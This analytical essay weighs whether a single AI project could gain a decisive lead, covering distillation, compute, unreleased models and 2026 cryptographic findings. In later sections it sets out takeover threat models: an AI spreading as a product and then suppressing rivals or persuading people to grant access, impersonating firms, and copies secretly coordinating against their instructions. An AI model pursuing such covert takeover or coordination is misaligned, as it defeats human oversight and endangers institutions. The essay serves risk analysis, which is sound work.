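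Mozilla's estimates no longer support a forecast that open models will catch up with closed ones. It estimated that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months, but METR has since found that the best public models are doubling theirs every 3.6 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could soon grow to as much as nine months.

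### How discoveries leave a company

Publication is the simplest way for the advantages to spread, and the one developers control most easily. An open-weight release gives away the finished model but usually not the details of how it was trained. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Companies also change their minds about openness. Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, while OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed and later released another open model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

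Researchers who change employers take unpublished know-how with them. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and the company then set up a new laboratory with researchers recruited from competitors. Less than a year later it released Muse Spark, about two months behind the leaders. Meta also had money and chips, so the recruits alone can't explain the recovery, but it shows how quickly a rich company can rejoin the leading group.

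Hanson's argument depends most on selling access, because this gives rivals some of the same feedback as the seller. But the seller decides how much feedback they get. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited what the model did with "suspected frontier-model requests", apparently meaning requests for help with building competing models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Anthropic now blocks such requests openly or passes them to a weaker model.

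Governments can also cut off access. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because there was a way around its safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way. According to @IT, when the software company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so the company defended itself with GLM, an open Chinese model.

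Imitation needs even less access. Once a product shows that something works, competitors know which approach to fund and can often work out roughly how it was done, though they still have to do the engineering themselves.

Stealing a model's weights would transfer the most at once. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialised chips, and its report describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it. Someone who stole a similar model could copy a trained digital mind but might lack the chips to run the copies.

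### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A follower sends the leader's model many problems, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. The follower's model learns more from a worked solution than from being told only whether its answer was right, so the follower avoids much of the trial and error that the leader went through. A follower with enough customer accounts can do this without spies or stolen files.

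On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The White House had made similar complaints in July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. @IT explains that developers complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights.

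Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, because American officials want support for restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

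American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October. If distillation was the main reason Chinese models kept close to American ones, they should fall further behind over the next year. But the American government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so a wider gap could have either cause. So far there is little sign of the gap widening on Raschka's measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. But its developers may have collected most of their training data before the new defences were in place.

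Distillation alone can't bring a follower level with the leader, however much it contributed to past progress. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, and the follower then needs a month to collect the model's answers and two months to train on them. The follower's model arrives five months after the leader first had the original. In the imitation model of the last section, distillation raises the copying rate, but only for abilities the leader already sells.

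### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their AI systems, that VP ≠ VNP. Whether the two classes are equal had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed both proofs that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that look almost the same. For a grid of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom one, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As the grid gets larger, the number of steps needed to calculate the determinant grows only moderately. The proofs establish that no method for calculating the permanent has such moderate growth, at least if the steps are additions and multiplications of ordinary numbers.

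Nobody had solved this problem for almost fifty years, and then two companies solved it with separate systems. Both systems were probably just good enough because the companies built them from similar published methods, training data and amounts of compute. That explains the result better than a secret trick that only one company had. In December both companies also reported that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

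Companies that release proofs on the same day may have found them weeks apart, though. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a competitor does, because otherwise it will lose the credit. Coincidences also attract more attention than problems that only one company solved, so a fair estimate of how often discoveries happen in parallel would have to count both.

Parallel discovery may also be unusually likely in mathematics, because everyone can see the famous open problems. The discoveries that matter for pulling ahead are about how to train AI, and companies often don't announce them. Outsiders would probably never hear that two laboratories had found the same training method in the same month, or that only one had found it.

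### The 2008 predictions about sharing

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems of different designs could share knowledge or improvements, while Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology became commercial.

Hanson was right about designs, since nearly all leading language models are transformers or close relatives of them. An improvement to the transformer can help any company that learns of it with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had said it would be much easier for an AI to change its own code than to sell the change to a friend "written on different source code". Today the source code is similar enough for such a change to carry over, and an improvement stays inside one company mostly because that company decides not to publish it.

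The evidence on sharing knowledge between AIs is more mixed. Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple after each saw one for the first time, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". This is roughly true of neural networks trained separately. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their weights if both began as copies of the same partly trained model, but the method generally fails for models trained from different starting points. Developers also train most new models from scratch, although Hanson's view might suggest that they would import knowledge from older ones.

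But knowledge spreads anyway, because one model can learn from another's written answers alone. This process, called distillation, works even between systems with quite different internal concepts, since the answers are in ordinary language or computer code. Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that AIs would find it hard to exchange thoughts directly, but wrong to infer that their knowledge would stay local. Hanson was closer on this second point, which matters more to whether one project pulls ahead.

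However, Hanson backed the wrong kind of shared content. He was enthusiastic about Cyc, a database of millions of facts about the world entered by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was close to worthless as a route to AI, and the systems that succeeded did not need it.

Yudkowsky also guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's, if someone found the right program. Nobody has found that program, though it may exist, and progress since then has depended on enormous increases in compute. A small secret project is therefore much less likely to outpace the world than he supposed, and whoever has the most chips has a large advantage.

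### Chips

Every developer can copy its AI, but each copy needs chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. A rival with an equally good and equally efficient model but a tenth of the chips could do the work of about two million. Spying, publication and distillation would not change that ratio.

MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the most successful open-weight developers, can copy their software as easily as Anthropic can, but they spend far less on the compute needed to run the copies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Spending is only a rough guide to who controls the world's chips, because companies pay different prices and rent from one another, but it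 is enough to show that the digital advantages are shared very unequally.

Developers behind the leaders have built similar models a little later, despite having less compute. Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train some models, though its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
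| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot came within two points of its score with about a tenth of its compute. Moonshot also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute.

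The training compute needed to match an ability that another developer's AI already has falls very quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found a factor of only about three, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and left out improvements made after a model's main training. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after about ten months if the requirement falls 16-fold a year, about seven months if it falls 60-fold, and more than two years if it falls threefold. Researchers observe lags of about seven months or less. Part of the fall in required compute may come from distillation, so it could slow down if leaders became better at preventing distillation.

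Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was further behind the leading models at release than Moonshot's was. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, but the two companies' best public models are about equal.

A chip shortage hinders running a model more than training one. Trailing developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by designing more efficient models. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, an average test task cost $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model. If prices reflected the compute used, Moonshot could run almost three times as many copies of Kimi K3 as Anthropic could of Claude Fable 5 on the same chips. But prices also include profit, and extra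 copies of a cheaper model help little with the hardest research if the model can't do it.

If AI takes over research, compute will matter more than one would guess from the current lags between developers. Today a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can follow a few months behind, because the leader's human researchers find the new methods and those methods leak. Once the leader's AI finds the methods, the leader can put ten times as many AI researchers on the next one and still have chips left for experiments. This favours a handful of large companies over everyone else, but gives none of them an obvious edge over the others.

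### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says the true gap is probably larger, because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before they did publicly.

Some AI models are unreleased or available only to selected customers. Epoch AI's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind had not released. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone, but offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has approved for security or biomedical work. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in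 the Firefox browser during testing.

A developer gains most from an unreleased model by using it for its own research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to company data summarised in heeki's newsletter *moving faster than policy*. The employees who told METR that AI made them 12 times as productive were using the company's most capable internal model. Competitors can't buy or distil such a model until it goes on sale.

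Anthropic has now limited this head start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that as an experiment the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait makes sense as a safety measure only if using the model immediately would speed up that research. How much it delays Anthropic's research depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces, which stays in use. Waiting 14 days sets the company back by little more than a day if the new model would make research 10% faster, and by a week if it would double the pace. A week is nearly as long as the interval between Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases that month.

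One company can be well ahead of another even if they release equally good models at the same time. Suppose both release in November, but one finished its model in October while the other finished in June and has been using it since. The second company is four months ahead, and may by then have something better in-house. Release dates can also exaggerate a gap, since a company that tests its models for longer before release will look further behind than it is. Nobody outside the leading companies knows which of these is happening, so either company could be several months ahead despite the eight-day gap in November.

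Two companies whose models get equal benchmark scores can still differ in how close they are to automating their research. A benchmark tests the finished model, but automation also depends on how well a company has reorganised its work around the model, which can change quickly. Chan and colleagues reported that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did without close supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points each month, a company on the same path but two months behind would have been at 16% in August, even though the two companies' public models might have looked nearly identical.

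## Whether one system could overpower human institutions

A project that got several months ahead of every other while AI was improving quickly would still have to overcome governments, armies and markets, as well as rival developers, to dominate the world. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the lead needed depends on the leader's circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every attack others can make now or invent later.

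Institutions already have some of the strengths of digital minds. A large firm works on thousands of problems at once and keeps its records and methods when its founders die. Markets combine knowledge that no single person has. Firms and states can also buy AI, so a system that tried to overpower them would face AI as well as people.

### Hall's argument for trading

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thought a lone AI would be foolish to compete with the rest of the world. As Tomasik summarises the argument, an AI that tried to become a superpower by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all its natural resources and physical capital. It would do much better to specialise, sell its services and gain wealth the way ambitious people usually do.

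Tyler's *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* quotes Hall's example of computer chips. An AI might learn to make better chips, but Intel would be improving too, so "you'll always be better off buying". This is the principle of comparative advantage, which applies even to an AI that is better than everyone at everything. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 programs or two batches of chips in a month, while a human firm can produce either ten programs or one batch. To make a batch, the AI gives up 50 programs and the firm gives up only ten. If the AI gives the firm 20 programs for each batch, both gain.

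So far, AI developers have behaved much as Hall expected, since most buy their chips and pay for them by selling access to their models or raising money from investors. But trade doesn't stop a very productive seller from becoming far richer than its customers. Hall also thought an AI would have to spend most of its resources earning income, leaving little for self-improvement. Tyler answers that even a small fraction of an enormous income would be an enormous research budget. He adds that if regulators kept the AI from sharing technology with Intel, it might stop waiting and overtake Intel by itself.

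Selling could even be a step towards taking over. Tomasik suggests that an AI could spread effectively by becoming a product that many people want to install. Once it was running everywhere, it might quietly suppress competing projects or persuade people to give it access to sensitive systems. Hall's argument is therefore a good reason to expect an AI to start by trading, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep trading once it could take what it wanted.

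Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives a separate reason to doubt that a lone system would improve itself very far. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, while science as a whole keeps learning. For example, an outsider, Alfred Wegener, argued for continental drift when most geologists rejected it. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower. Tyler replies that an AI researcher can be cloned, so the step from one researcher to a community could be very short.

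Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well, so his prediction is no longer a reason to expect a slow start.

### How much of the world is enough?

Hall's comparison can be quantified using Christiano's example of a billion-dollar team, from the discussion in Grace's reading group. Christiano thought the team would need a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete the world. If it had been producing about as much as it spent, that gain would have raised its output to $10 trillion a year, or an eighth of world output, which was then about $80 trillion.

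The leading projects are now much bigger, and one that spends $100 billion a year would need a gain of only about 150-fold to reach the same share of today's larger economy. Christiano's objection, like Hanson's, is therefore much weaker against the largest developers. But this calculation treats all kinds of production as equivalent. A project could become 150 times as productive at research within a year without gaining any steel, food or soldiers.

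Christiano also argued from history that new technologies usually spread. An invention earns more when more people use it, so a small group normally sells or leases what it has. In wartime a group may prefer to keep an invention from the enemy, but it still has reason to share it with allies, until only a handful of factions are left. Anyone who expects AI to give one small group control therefore has to explain why AI is different. Christiano thought a sudden jump in productivity could make it different, but that such a jump was conceivable rather than likely.

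Diegocaleiro, who had replied that controlling the right armies might be enough, added that a project could also steal wealth. If it stole wealth faster than the world economy created it, it would eventually own most of what others had made. Blocking only certain developments, such as a competitor's AI, might take even less power.

Christiano answered that a project relying on theft would have to be better at stealing than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought an AI might do well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Diegocaleiro suggested subtler methods. An AI could impersonate a company wherever the company exists only as a name, a signature and a bank account.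 Like the Italian mafia, it could also combine legitimate business with theft and with attacks on the people who hold the police together.

Christiano took a sudden change in the value of resources more seriously as a route to dominance. A company that owned 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research abruptly became the world's most valuable activity and the company did most of it. If the change were gradual, others would see it coming and buy in. They have now had several years' warning about AI in general and have invested heavily in it, so a surprise would have to come from something more specific, such as a training method that only one project knew about.

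### Do copies work well together?

A project that wanted to act against institutions would rely on large numbers of copies of its AI. Bostrom and Shulman expected copies to cooperate better than employees because they share goals. Copies do at least start with the same goals, but those may not be their owner's goals. If training has gone wrong, every copy has the same fault. In a company with a thousand human employees, some may refuse an order or report a crime. If a company uses a million copies of one model instead, there may be none that object to the company's bad orders or to a plan of the model's own.

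Grace notes that all the copies of a program together could be far more capable than humanity and still not form a single power, because different people would own them and use them for different ends. Millions of customers with conflicting interests already use the leading models. Copies of these models could act together only if they put a shared aim above their instructions and could coordinate undetected.

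Experiments on teams of AI agents have had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from three developers and four sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of text to generate, so teams could not score higher just by generating more. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent.

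When the agents worked independently and unchecked, errors multiplied about 17-fold compared with a single agent. A coordinator reduced this to about fourfold. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks by itself. These were small teams of 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a million better ones could do. The difference between tasks is more likely to last, because it follows from the same reasoning as Amdahl's law.

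Teams look better when they can use more computing power. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 model directing several smaller Claude Sonnet 4 models beat a single Opus 4 by 90% on the company's internal test of research questions. The team of models generated roughly four times as much text as a single agent typically does. A project with plenty of chips may find the extra computation worthwhile. But much of the gain probably came from the extra work rather than from cooperation itself.

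Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in computing costs, they had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The copies could divide the work as long as there were many separate faults to fix. But compiling Linux was one huge task, and every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy could debug different files.

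That failure bears on Hall's point about scientific communities. People with different training make different mistakes, so one may notice what the others have missed, whereas copies of one model are more likely to miss the same thing. An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can probably fool all of them, so a large group of copies is more fragile than its size suggests.

A project could train varied models to reduce this risk, although even models from different companies have much in common. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Institutions that rely on several AI suppliers may therefore have less protection than they think.

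### Matching whatever a hostile AI does

Institutions may not need to predict an attacker's plans if their AI is as good as the attacker's. Christiano developed this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes guarantee doing at least as well as an opponent by adopting the opponent's strategy.

Suppose an AI with hostile goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% in 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If the AI's best plan is to build factories, invest in research or form alliances, each group can do the same with the help of its own AI. Every group should then end up with about as much influence as the hostile AI, and people together should keep about 99%. People don't have to decide in advance what to use that influence for, because wealth and security are useful for almost any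 purpose.

This is Hanson's objection applied to power. Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true and discussed many ways it could fail.

The most basic problem is that people may not have AI they can trust. If developers know how to make AI capable but not how to make it pursue its users' aims, the 99 groups can't safely delegate to their systems, while the hostile AI can simply work for itself. The groups' own systems might even side with it. AIs with other goals would then control part of the 99% of resources that people seem to control.

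People are also more vulnerable than software because they need air, food and a tolerable climate. An AI that needs none of these could threaten or start a war that leaves both sides poorer but kills only the people. A group of people can't use that strategy, because they would die too. If an AI is willing to carry out terrible threats, people can't easily do the same. They also can't easily protect themselves from persuasion by cutting off all communication.

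Slow adoption is a more ordinary problem. If AI ability doubles every month and a government agency takes six months to approve each new version, the agency will be defending itself with systems a sixty-fourth as capable as the best available, even if it has the money and the legal right to buy better ones. At today's rate of progress, the same delay leaves institutions much less far behind, so those that cope now could fail later just because AI is improving faster.

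The strategy-stealing assumption also requires people to know the attacker's strategy, or at least to have AI that could find it. A project with a large private lead might use a method that nobody else's AI can find for months. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good argument if several developers stay close together in capability, but it can't be used to show that they will stay close.

### The Spanish conquests and the nuclear monopoly

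In Grace's reading group, JoshuaFox offered the Spanish conquests as examples of a decisive advantage. In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, each starting with a few hundred men. JoshuaFox argued that two such victories suggest a real advantage, though one alone might have been luck.

Others objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they were largely immune and their opponents were not. The Spaniards also took rulers hostage, and many local people who resented those rulers joined them. The objection is well founded. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies helped besiege the Aztec capital in 1521, after a smallpox epidemic there. JoshuaFox was also wrong to suppose that Cortés had no reinforcements. Cortés won over most of a force of about a thousand men that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him.

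Kokotajlo, joining the discussion years later, replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This is a fair answer to the objection that an AI would have to defeat humanity unaided, and it fits diegocaleiro's point about needing only the right armies. The conquests are a weaker precedent for a world in which several groups have advanced AI. The Aztecs could not consult other Spaniards about Cortés's plans, but a government today can consult a rival company's model. That protection would fail if every faction took advice from copies of the same model that were secretly working together.

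The American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949 suggests that a large technological lead may not be enough to overpower the rest of the world. The United States did not take over the world, though the participants disagreed about whether it could have. Its early advantage was smaller than it sounds, since it had only about 13 bombs in 1947. One participant said that controlling the world afterwards would have been very hard. Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate by the same means.

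The restraint the United States showed during its nuclear monopoly may not carry over to AI. Another participant, drawing on Bostrom, argued that the United States would have refused a gamble with even odds of global control or destruction, but that an AI with different attitudes to risk might accept it. Tomasik adds that AI could allow much closer surveillance than in the 1940s, so a country might keep a monopoly on superintelligence without bombing anyone. Davidson argued that economic growth alone might also put such a country ahead.

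In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given a United Nations body authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected other countries to outvote it there, and tested its own bomb three years later. A rival has little reason to accept rules written by the leader if it expects to catch up. If it doesn't, it may look for another way to stop the leader.

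### Sabotage by rival states

A project's own government is likely to act first. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected states that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor or take control of the projects involved. He thought large projects would be easy to watch, but one designed to be secret from the start might be hard to trace. Today's frontier projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them much easier to find than the small hidden team Bostrom worried about.

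Foreign governments can't nationalise an American or Chinese company, but they can attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to stop a rival that was preparing to dominate it with AI. It could begin with espionage and then secretly interfere with training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power stations and cooling systems that data centres depend on, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each major power could do this to the others, none could expect to achieve dominance without interference. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

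If the argument is right, followers can prevent a takeover as long as they can still damage the leader, even if growth is accelerating and they are falling further behind in research. This is a much lower standard than Hanson's, because damaging a data centre is easier than inventing a better AI.

Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance in time to stop it. Building a huge data centre takes years and is visible from space. Better software on existing chips is much harder to see, and it is the source of progress in models of an intelligence explosion where the supply of chips stays fixed. If the decisive progress took a few months, a rival might still be debating its intelligence reports when the leader became strong enough to protect itself. A rival might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and strike too early.

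Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make their intentions clear and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to lead to a wider war. It is still uncertain whether a government would bomb a nuclear-armed country over software whose power it could not measure. An attack might also fail to stop the project. A participant in the reading group suggested Operation Opera, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, as a precedent, but Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. Destroying a data centre would slow an AI project, but the project could keep copies of its model elsewhere and might then work harder to hide them.

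### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

An AI that wanted to overpower institutions would gain a great deal from breaking the cryptography that protects their communications and money. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers, which is far easier than recovering them from their product. Anyone who found a fast way to reverse such a calculation could read secret messages or impersonate a bank.

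On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to publish. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they restricted access to the findings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that they also began adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with attacks on cryptography.

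The December discoveries followed related work in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to attack a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the December findings do concern algorithms in use and called the discovery new and "valid", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

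Two companies have this ability, which is some evidence for Hanson's view that capabilities are widely shared. It suggests that neither company could have kept the ability to itself for long. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". But they haven't revealed whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are deliberately withholding the exact dates, so one may have been several months ahead of the other. They are also two of the richest developers, so their results tell us little about how soon a smaller one could do the same.

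Governments reacted quickly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic standards for America's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use mathematics that the weaknesses do not affect. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include making an inventory of vulnerable systems and replacing hardware where necessary. The NSA called the findings a significant threat, though it and two other agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger. The British agency agreed the next day.

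They could react quickly because the replacement already existed. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's cryptography, and researchers had spent years preparing for one. CNA reports that 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection by December. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its cryptography. Institutions would find it much harder to respond to an AI discovery in a field where nobody had prepared a remedy.

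Even with a remedy available, the change will take years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Governments have longer timetables:

| Who is changing | Target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 |
| Critical American federal systems | End of 2030 |
| Highest-priority British services | Start of 2031 |
| Remaining British systems | 2035 |

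The American date comes from an executive order of June 2026. AFCEA reports that the order had already brought the deadline forward. The order also gave agencies 30 days to put someone in charge of the change, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. After the December warning, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest priorities. Its technology chief thought the timetable was sufficient and said it would stay under review.

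Gongora describes a similar delay among organisations that his colleagues at De Montfort University have approached about stronger encryption. These organisations accept that the threat is real and that they must act, but ask whether they can wait a few more years. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because certain security chips are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Such slow adoption would undermine strategy-stealing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

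It is hard to judge how much power the findings would have given an attacker. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported on the day of the NSA's warning that the significance of the findings was unclear, and reading some secret messages would fall far short of ruling the world. But for a few months, a small number of people knew about weaknesses unknown to the institutions that relied on this cryptography. Those institutions were safe partly because the people who knew decided to tell the government, which a hostile AI or a company that wanted to dominate would not have done.

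Theft could have the same result. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hacking, so someone could steal a code-breaking method from the laboratory that found it. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Faster upgrades will protect new messages but not those already copied.
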